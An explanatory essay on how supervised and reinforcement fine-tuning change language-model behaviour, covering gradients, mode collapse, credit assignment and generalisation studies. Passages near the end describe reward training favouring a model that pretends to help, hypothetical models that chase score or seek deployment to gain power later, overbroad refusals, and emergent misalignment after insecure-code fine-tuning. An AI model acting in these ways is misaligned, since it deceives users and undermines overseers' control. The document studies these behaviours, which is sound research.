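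One behaviour can also have several mechanisms. On some prompts ending in "an", switching off all six neurons hardly changed the prediction. These included stock phrases such as "to give you an", which the model still completed with "example". Something other than those six neurons was enough to make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

Most tokens probably depend on several mechanisms at once. After "Diagnostic services play an", the six neurons help make "essential" more likely than "crucial", but another part of the network has to supply the idea that the services are important, so neither mechanism produces "essential" alone.

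Sorting a model's outputs by mechanism and by effect will probably give different lists, which matters to anyone who wants to count or remove behaviours. If a developer switched off the multiplication community to stop a model from finding prime factors, its unit conversions would probably suffer too. Switching off the "an" community would still leave the model writing "an" in familiar phrases such as "an example".

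### Looking for refusal

Nothing in the classification corresponds to refusing, which is unsurprising because the prompts were mostly passages from web pages and encyclopedia articles rather than requests. The list of labels also didn't include refusal, so a community that contributed to refusal would have been given a different label.

Using harmful requests as prompts would help, but the test of necessity would still have a problem. Suppose a model always refuses a certain request, opening with "I" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. Switching off a group of neurons changes these figures to 5% and 95%. The divergence is

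0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.14

which is well above the threshold of 0.7. The group would count as necessary for the prediction, although the model refuses just as often without it. The opposite error is possible too. If the model opens both its refusals and replies like D with "I can't", a test on the first token could miss a group that decides between the two.

A better test would have the model write whole replies with and without the group, and have a judge decide which are refusals. The group would be necessary if the refusal rate fell sharply without it, and sufficient if the rate stayed about the same when the other neurons were off. This would take far more work than measuring one token. The researcher would also have to define refusal first, and the main attraction of the method is that it avoids this.

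It is also unclear whether the group would be small. The closest evidence here on a broad ability comes from a 2025 paper by Michaud and colleagues, who tried to cut a general language model down to one that only predicts Python code. After some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Their way of choosing neurons was simple, and a better one might get better results, but the finding suggests that the ability to predict Python code isn't confined to a particular set of neurons.

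Refusing may be different, because it involves choosing between two kinds of reply. The "say a capital" neuron shows that a very small part of a network can change the outcome of such a choice, even though knowing the capitals requires much more of the network. A small group of neurons might likewise control whether a model refuses, while recognising a forged document and wording the refusal depend on neurons throughout the network. That group would pass a test of necessity but would probably fail a test of sufficiency that covered most of the layers, since a model reduced to those few neurons could no longer tell which requests to refuse.

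## What supervised and reinforcement training each strengthen

A developer who wants a model to refuse more often usually trains it on supplied replies or on its own scored replies, and the updates change whichever parameters affect the probabilities of those replies. This is easier than looking for the neurons that control refusing.

### The two gradients

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x. Supervised training on a target reply y* moves the parameters in the direction

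∇ log π(y* | x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this gradient has one term for each target token.

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the supervised gradient on these logits, which pushes the target token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to its own probability. A target token with a probability of 0.10 gets a push of 0.90, while one at 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01.

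Reinforcement training tries to increase the average reward. Its gradient is

E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from the model

Here r(x, y) is the reward for the reply, and E is the average over the replies the model might write. Both formulas contain the gradient of a log-probability, but y* is one fixed text, while y can be anything the model produces.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is the total probability of the replies that succeed. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses this to define a set of correct replies for each prompt. Every reply in the set gets the same reward, whatever its wording, much as an operant includes every movement that closes the switch.

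Supervised training can also be written as a kind of reinforcement training. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that its gradient equals that of reinforcement training in which only an exact copy of the target earns a reward, and that reward is divided by the target's current probability. So the two methods differ in which replies earn a reward and in how much weight an improbable reply gets.

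### One step on three replies

Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" (probability 0.30), "four" (0.10) or the wrong answer "5" (0.60). To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each whole reply as a single option with its own logit.

If either correct form earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.40. The expected gradient on each logit is

p × (reward − average reward)

which is 0.18 for "4", 0.06 for "four" and −0.24 for "5". A step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits. A supervised step of the same size towards "four" adds −0.30, 0.90 and −0.60 instead.

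| | "4" | "four" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| After a reinforcement step that rewards both correct forms | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 |
| After a supervised step towards "four" | 0.279 | 0.308 | 0.413 |
| Best result with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 |

The reinforcement step makes both correct forms, "four" and "4", more probable. The supervised step triples the probability of "four" but makes "4" less probable.

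The fall in the probability of "4" depends partly on the size of the step. With a step a tenth as large, the probability rises slightly, to about 0.3015, because the logit of "5" falls twice as fast as the logit of "4". But if the developer keeps training on "four" alone, the probability of "4" eventually falls towards zero.

The last row of the table involves a common addition to reinforcement training, which is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model under this penalty:

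π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. With β equal to 1, each correct reply's probability is multiplied by e, and dividing by the new total puts 0.644 on correct answers. "4" is still three times as probable as "four", since both have the same reward. A weaker penalty puts more probability on correct answers but leaves that ratio alone. With β equal to 0.1, the model is right more than 99.9% of the time and the ratio is still 3 to 1.

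### What changes when replies share parameters

Separate logits are the least realistic part of the example. Replies in a real model share parameters, so an update also changes the logits of replies that nobody sampled or supplied. Suppose the logits of "4" and "four" both include a shared number, which we can think of as the model's tendency to give the answer four in any form. The supervised step towards "four" now also raises the shared number, by 0.60, and the new probabilities are 0.342 for "4", 0.379 for "four" and 0.278 for "5". The probability of "4" now rises instead of falling, even though the target is the same as before.

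Supervised training on one wording can strengthen a whole functional class of replies if the network represents what those replies have in common. The choice of targets or rewards therefore doesn't determine which class of replies becomes more probable.

### How a rewarded class narrows

In the reinforcement step, "4" grows by 28% and "four" by only 13%, although both receive the same reward. The model writes "4" more often, so more of the updates reinforce it.

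Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of example, with a separate logit for each outcome and infinitely small steps. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct outcomes have the same advantage, so the more probable one pulls ahead.

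By the formula, "four" eventually becomes a less likely answer to the arithmetic question, even though the scorer rewards it every time. When the probability of "5" has fallen to 0.10, "4" has reached 0.80 and "four" is back at 0.10, where it started. When "5" has fallen to 0.01, "4" is at 0.95 and "four" is down to 0.04.

The reward doesn't correct this, Lochab and colleagues explain, because once all the probability is on correct replies, every way of dividing it among them gives the same average reward. A model that only ever writes "4" scores as well as one that writes both forms equally often. In an artificial test with three correct outputs, chance differences in the early samples were enough to make one output dominate, even when all three started out equally probable.

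Small training batches also make rare correct replies harder to reinforce. If "four" has a probability of 0.01, it has about an 8% chance of appearing in a batch of eight, and when it doesn't appear, nothing in the batch rewards it directly. Lochab and colleagues argue that such replies can't recover. That is probably too strong for a real model, where rewarding one correct reply may also raise the probability of another through shared parameters.

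Sinha and colleagues also overstate their case when they call the collapse inevitable under any regularisation. Their formula describes training on the average reward alone. If training also penalises moving away from the starting model, the best result keeps the original ratio between correct replies, as the last row of the table shows. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero.

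In practice, this kind of training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that every such update has a bias towards replies the model already favours, so the bias alone can't explain why training sometimes does teach a model to solve new problems. Its explanation is that most updates go to problems where at least one of eight attempts has succeeded. A model with a success rate of one in eight is almost certain to succeed somewhere in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can only concentrate its answers. (One success in eight may be luck, though. With a true success rate of 1%, 256 attempts would all fail about 8% of the time.)

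Sinha and colleagues reward rare replies more by dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the batch. If six replies in a batch of eight are "4" and two are "four", a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each "4" and 4 for each "four", so both forms receive 8 in total. On a two-dimensional grid task with several equally good end points, this method cut the distance from the intended distribution to about a ninth of what standard training gave. In four dimensions, the improvement was only about 29%.

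This method requires someone to decide which replies count as the same outcome. If every distinct text is its own outcome, eight long replies will almost certainly be eight outcomes, each with a one-eighth share. The method then multiplies every reward by eight, which does not encourage variety. Lochab and colleagues must make a similar decision, and their theory treats all solutions that use the same reasoning strategy as one. Their remedy adds a penalty that favours equal probabilities within the correct set. It improved results by up to 10 percentage points on one competition test when models had 64 attempts per problem.

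How much narrowing matters depends on what the class contains. Few people would mind if a model stopped writing "four". But if a scorer rewards every reply that leaves the user without a usable fake doctor's note, an honest refusal (reply A) and a cheerful but useless template (reply C) earn the same reward. If the model starts out writing such templates more often than refusals, the templates will gain faster, and the developer may end up with a model that pretends to help.

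### Which tokens get the credit

A scorer usually gives one number to a whole reply, but the update has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several replies to a prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three replies out of eight are correct, each correct reply has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

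Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update favours the tokens of the mistake as much as those of the correction. Over many samples, steps that rarely lead to success should become less likely, but a single reply doesn't show which of its tokens contributed to the reward.

Developers often use one batch of replies for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the replies, so the training method multiplies each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old. GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token and limits how far it can move. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a token whose ratio leaves the permitted range gets a gradient of zero.

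Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that this mixes two units, because the reward belongs to the whole reply. They argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the reply:

s = (π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a correct reply has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.9. With the limits that Zheng and colleagues used for GRPO, only the token at 1.5 drops out of the update. In GSPO the ratio for the reply is about 1.08, far above the upper limit of 1.0004, so the whole reply drops out.

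In the GSPO experiments, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned more from the same amount of computing. The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. About 10% of the parts used for a given reply changed after each update, which made the token ratios unstable. This is good evidence that token ratios cause problems in such models, but weaker evidence for a general rule about matching units. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GSPO's ratio is still a biased correction because of the exponent 1/|y|. Without the exponent, the ratio is unbiased but varies too much.

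Neither kind of ratio shows which tokens led to the reward. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, and the two methods have the same gradient.

**Units between the token and the reply.** *MA-RLHF* (2024) assigns credit to "macro actions", runs of several tokens that count as one decision. This helps when a method discounts rewards that come many decisions later. With a discount of 1% per decision, a reward at the end of a 200-token reply counts for only 13% of its value at the first token. If the reply is split into 40 macro actions of five tokens each, the reward counts for 67% at the first macro action. *HISPO* (2026) also groups tokens into segments, and places the boundaries according to how uncertain the model is about the next token.

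Training also seems to have most of its effect on the minority of tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions in a Qwen model's reasoning. At about half of them, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the next token was almost certain. The high-entropy positions often held words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", after which the reasoning could go in different directions.

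They then ran reinforcement training using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for updates, and compared average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the gain in reasoning.

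Part of this follows from the gradient. If the model was already 99.9% sure of a token, the push on that token's logit is only 0.001 times the advantage. More surprisingly, leaving out the low-entropy tokens improved the two larger models. The evidence comes almost entirely from one family of models on mathematics, and Wang and colleagues find their result for a Llama model less convincing because its scores were low. The low-entropy tokens are also still part of the behaviour. A model that writes "suppose" at the right moment still has to finish the sentence, but it could mostly do that before reinforcement training.

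### Methods between supervised and reinforcement training

Many training methods combine features of supervised and reinforcement training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), like the work of Song and colleagues, fits a model to its own successful replies. It shows that GRPO, after some simplification, reduces to this method when the reward is yes or no. The method rewards the same class of replies as ordinary reinforcement training.

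Wu and colleagues still train on the supplied reply, but they multiply each target token's gradient by the token's current probability, which cancels the division by that probability in their account of supervised training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 15.9 to 31.6, compared with 18.0 after ordinary supervised training. The target is still a single text, so a narrow target can't be the only reason ordinary supervised training did badly here. The method barely raises the probability of tokens that are very improbable under the model, so it should be poor at teaching anything really new.

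Changing the weights also leaves teacher forcing in place, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out.

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of replies, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known version, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Wu and colleagues describe it as combining imitation and reinforcement in one loss. Like supervised training, it usually works on existing replies, but it also uses a judgement about which reply is better.

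The unit here is a comparison, but training on it can also change the probability of answers outside the pair. In the example with separate logits, suppose a rater prefers "four" to "5". One step (with the method's strength setting at 1) raises "four" to 0.199 and lowers "5" to 0.439. It also raises "4" to 0.362, although "4" was not in the pair. Suppose instead that the rater prefers "four" to "4" because it looks better in a sentence. The same step lowers "4" to 0.192 and raises the wrong answer, "5", from 0.600 to 0.634. The rater judged only the wording, but "4" lost more probability than "four" gained, and the difference went to "5".

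In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own replies and a second model, the teacher, grades them token by token. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) contrasts this with supervised training on the teacher's text, which gives every teacher token the same credit. Both methods try to bring the student's distribution closer to the teacher's, but they measure the divergence in opposite directions. In on-policy distillation, the credit for a token is

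log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "four" 0.45 and "5" 0.05, the credits are 0.51, 1.50 and −2.48. "Four" gets more credit than "4" because the student underuses it more. A plain reward does the opposite. The teacher's habits replace the scorer's class, so the student can become as varied or as repetitive as the teacher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that variety falls when a model, given sampled demonstrations, serves as its own teacher.

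### Whether training selects patterns inside the model

Supervised and reinforcement training both adjust the probabilities of outputs by changing the parameters of the computation that produces them. Some researchers therefore think that training selects internal patterns rather than outputs.

Alex Turner made an influential version of this argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The update can't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot had none. Turner concludes that a trained agent probably won't care mainly about reward.

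Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed a related account, the behavioural selection model, in 2025. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes it as a way to ask which "cognitive patterns" cause behaviour that leads training to keep those patterns. Training can favour several patterns equally. One model might pursue a high score for its own sake, another might pursue deployment so that it can gain power later, and a third might have a collection of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering users. All three would behave the same in training but could behave very differently afterwards.

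The doctor's note is a simpler case. Suppose a scorer rewards refusals of requests for forged documents. A model might refuse because it recognises a forgery, or because it reacts to the word "fake". Both patterns produce reply A and earn the same reward, so the score doesn't favour either. But only the second would make the model refuse a request for a fake newspaper front page for a school play.

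Turner has since narrowed the claims in his 2022 essay. He withdrew the statement that reward in general reinforces the computations that come before it. The gradient supports this correction because it depends on how each parameter affects the probability of the reply. A component can be active before a rewarded reply and still make that reply less likely, in which case the update would weaken the component. In 2023 he also limited the essay to methods that learn from scored actions without a model of the environment.

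One commenter on the essay disputes the conclusion, arguing that developers use gradient descent precisely to find policies that earn a lot of reward. A model that understands its situation and picks whatever it expects to score well might earn more reward than one that simply tries to do the task, in which case training would favour it. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's robot is also a poor guide to language models, which learn about rewards and training from text before reinforcement begins. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he had not yet worked out what difference pretraining makes.

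According to the follow-up post on behavioural selection, the model also leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them, though such reflection could turn out to be their main cause.

The selection view is strongest in its claim that rewards can't distinguish patterns that produce the same replies. It is much weaker at predicting which pattern a model will end up with. A gradient step adjusts all the parameters at once rather than choosing between complete patterns, so it may strengthen both the detection of forgeries and the reaction to "fake". Researchers also have no agreed way to say where one pattern stops and another starts. The neurons behind the word after "an" show that several components can share a job that would mostly still get done without any one of them.

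## How far trained behaviour spreads: the experiments

Researchers can find out which class of behaviour training has changed by testing the model on inputs that the training didn't cover. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for fake doctor's notes. If the model also refuses to write fake payslips, the training has affected a broader class than replies about doctors. If it even refuses to write a fake newspaper front page for a school play, the change has spread further than the developer wanted.

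### A new rule for the same task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a skill learned under one rule carries over to another rule. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks.

In a card game called GeneralPoints, the model has to write a formula that equals 24, using the number on each of four cards once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompt, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompt. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows a route through a city. It had to choose directions such as "north" and "east" during training, and directions such as "left" and "right" in the test.

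Chu and colleagues started with a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. They gave one copy more supervised training on expert answers and another copy reinforcement training, using the same amount of computing for each. The table gives scores under the new rule, measured as the share of games solved for the cards and the share of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Starting point | More supervised training | Reinforcement training |
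|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Treating the unit as a surface pattern, such as "writes 10 for a king", would have predicted the supervised results. Treating it as a functional class, such as "makes 24 under the stated rule", would have predicted the direction of the reinforcement results, though a score of 15% is weak evidence that the model had mastered that class.

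Chu and colleagues also tested the models on new images while keeping the rule the same. They trained the models on routes in New York and tested them on routes around the world. Reinforcement training raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised training lowered it from 16.7% to 11.1%. The test has only 18 routes, so the fall from 3 correct routes to 2 is weak evidence that supervised training made the models worse. The rise from 3 to 14 is too large to dismiss.

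The two copies' training differed in more than the kind of update. In reinforcement training, the model could try a card problem up to five times, with an error message after each failure, while each supervised example contained only one correct answer. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, reinforcement training improved the score under the new card rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts, but only 0.48 with one. Much of reinforcement training's advantage in the card game therefore depended on the extra attempts.

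To check whether the data was responsible, they ran supervised training on records that included mistakes and error messages. Scores under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that supervised training itself was the cause. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) relies on this result to argue that memorisation is caused by the objective rather than the quality of the data. But the check varied only one aspect of the data, and did not test what happens when the rule itself varies from one training example to the next.

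### What the supervised models had learned

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

In the Sokoban training data, the moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In some tests, the prompt gave them new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. After supervised training on the correct moves alone, Qwen solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves.

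Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt asked for the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play the game, but it no longer followed the instruction about names. The success rate in the ordinary test can't show whether a model has lost the skill or is using the wrong names.

Next, they replaced the names in each training example with four random words and explained them in the prompt. Qwen then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names, and none in the fake version. The training objective was the same, but the model had learned something like "write 'up' in this position" with fixed names and "write whatever word the prompt uses for 'up'" with varied names. A model seems to learn to use a part of its context only if that part makes a difference during training.

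Varying the card rules doesn't fully answer Chu and colleagues. It raised Qwen's score from 23% to 71% when every face card counted as 5, but only from 6% to 7% when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues tested. Problems under that rule need sums with numbers the model never had to use in training, so following the rule isn't enough to solve them.

Training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers brought that score to 86%, and adding varied rules brought it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement training. But the worked reasoning came from another Qwen model that had had reinforcement training on the same task, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct solutions. The supervised model was therefore imitating the results of reinforcement training. The Sokoban comparison also favours supervised training, because reinforcement training worked poorly there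 for Llama, which solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles.

### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement training usually exposes a model to many more replies than supervised training does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics, including science questions and planning.

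Reinforcement training raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct reply per problem did about as well as reinforcement training in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. However, reinforcement training had used eight replies per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger supervised datasets:

| Supervised dataset | Replies | Result on other tasks |
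|---|---|---|
| One correct reply per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement training |
| As many correct replies as in reinforcement training | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many replies in total, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About the same |

In the last dataset, about 98,000 of the replies had a wrong final answer. Imitating them still helped, though a researcher who grouped replies only by whether they were right would have expected harm. Hou and colleagues suggest that these replies helped because they still contained correct steps. This is plausible, since Gandhi and colleagues had found that wrong solutions with useful reasoning moves worked as well as correct ones for priming a small model.

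The solution method may be a better unit here than the reply. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in the replies and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on other tasks. This doesn't prove that the methods caused the improvement, because larger datasets also contain more of everything else. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of replies fixed and change only the number of methods.

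The source of the replies also mattered: those from the reinforcement-trained model transferred better than those from a larger, stronger Qwen model. The best of the large datasets took 90% of its replies from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen, and training on it gave a better average than reinforcement training. As in the work of Lin and colleagues, supervised training did best when most of its examples came from a reinforcement-trained model.

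Some of the apparent differences in reasoning may be differences in format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2%, the model with reinforcement training 45.7%, and the one trained on single replies from the stronger model 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% probably means that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of that model's replies. Counting the replies with a readable answer would show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

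### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of supervised and reinforcement training measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones that generalise.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much of a model's old abilities are lost under supervised training and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The models with supervised training lost more of their old abilities than those trained with reinforcement learning.

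To explain this, they looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either kind of training. The best one was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting model on prompts from the new task:

E[ D_KL( π₀(y | x) ‖ π(y | x) ) ]

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network, where the researchers could measure everything more precisely, it accounted for 96%. Changes in the weights and activations were much poorer predictors of forgetting.

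The image network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement training rewarded any correct label. In one supervised version, the target was always 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones.

The invented figures below show why the choice matters. The starting network already puts most of the probability on the five even labels, and two trained networks reach the same accuracy in different ways.

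| | Label 0 | Each other even label | Each odd label | Accuracy | Divergence from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 90% | 0 |
| Trained to give any even label | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 99% | 0.14 |
| Trained to give 0 | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 99% | 3.16 |

If the unit is the functional class "gives an even label", the two trained networks behave identically, and there is no reason to expect one to forget more than the other. The difference appears only in the probabilities they assign to individual labels.

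Shenfeld and colleagues then chose supervised labels that made every answer correct while keeping the network as close as possible to its starting point. The network forgot less when trained on these labels than when trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that supervised updates don't cause extra forgetting by themselves, at least in a small network.

They also compared four training methods on the science questions. Two trained the model on its own replies and two on replies from other models. One method in each pair also used wrong replies as examples of what to avoid.

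| Who wrote the replies | Correct replies only | Correct and wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Fine-tuning on its own successes: forgets less | GRPO: forgets less |
| Other models | Ordinary supervised training: forgets more | SimPO, a preference method: forgets more |

The results differ between rows but hardly between columns. Training on the model's own replies protected the old abilities, because those replies are already fairly probable and making them more probable doesn't require a large change.

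Shenfeld and colleagues offer a proof that reinforcement training ends up at the perfect solution closest to the starting model, assuming that each update fits the model almost exactly to its current successes. Ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily fit it that closely, and in the earlier arithmetic example they caused "4" to displace "four". The experiments therefore support the claim that reinforcement training stays close to the starting model better than the proof does.

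### Separating the signal from the data

The data are the replies a model trains on, and the signal is the rule that turns those replies into updates. Chu and colleagues changed both at once. Their two copies of Llama trained on replies by different writers, with different numbers of attempts and different weights on each token, so the scores can't show which of these differences mattered.

Several later experiments kept the signal fixed and changed only the data. Lin and colleagues varied the names of the moves, Hou and colleagues the number and source of the replies, and Shenfeld and colleagues the labels. Each change greatly affected how supervised training spread, so the claim that supervised training memorises regardless of the data looks wrong.

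The training signal can also change the result, even when the target replies stay the same. Wu and colleagues kept the replies used in supervised training and changed only the weight on each token. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, ordinary supervised training lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition from 6.68 to 2.48, while the reweighted version raised it to 8.56.

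Rewards can also affect a model through its training data, as when researchers fine-tune it on another model's successful replies. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model reproduced that model's balance of learning and forgetting. A developer who has such outputs may therefore get the same benefit without reinforcement updates, though producing them requires reinforcement training.

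Software errors can also distort results. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that bugs in the training framework caused some of the reported gains of other methods over the usual order of supervised and then reinforcement training. After the researchers fixed the bugs, the usual order gave the best results.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

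Reinforcement training depends on what the model already writes, so it can fail to get started. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised stage in the card game, every reinforcement run failed because the model's replies were too long and disorganised to earn rewards.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement training gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes it use its existing ones more often. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images, measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

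They found the narrowing described earlier. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true.

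| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Training makes the model much better at the first problem and worse at the second. With one attempt, the gain on the first is larger than the loss on the second. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost always solves both, while the trained model usually fails the second.

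A starting model might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly, with at least one correct line of reasoning for 24. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with correct reasoning for 23. The samples are small, but they make lucky guessing an unlikely explanation. Guessing is even less likely in programming, where code must pass a set of tests.

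Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement training mostly makes successful lines of reasoning more frequent and doesn't create new ones. If the unit is a line of reasoning, we would expect this result from the gradient. A researcher who measured only first-attempt accuracy would have reported a new ability.

The conclusion depends on how many attempts count as realistic. A language model gives every text some probability, so in a weak sense it can already produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a proof with enough attempts, so they stop at about a thousand. For a user who asks once, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 80% is a real change in what the model can do.

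*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, at least for training with a curriculum, which orders the problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. This could work by making each step of a solution more likely. Suppose a solution needs four unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It would find the solution about once in 100 million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, it would find the solution about once in 16 attempts. Skinner trained rats step by step in much the same way.

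Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a result about the training methods they tested. They also report that distillation, here meaning supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning, did give models new reasoning patterns. This fits the distinction between data and signal, because the stronger model's text can contain steps that the weaker model would almost never sample.

### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

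The researchers in the studies described so far hoped that training would spread, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a case where it spread in a way nobody had intended. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on replies that contained code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

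If the units were tokens or surface patterns, we would not expect this result, since an insecure program and a hostile answer to a general question share almost no text. A functional class such as "replies that harm the user" fits the result better because it covers both. A broader class, such as "what a malicious assistant would write", also covers both and explains why the new answers could be toxic as well as unhelpful.

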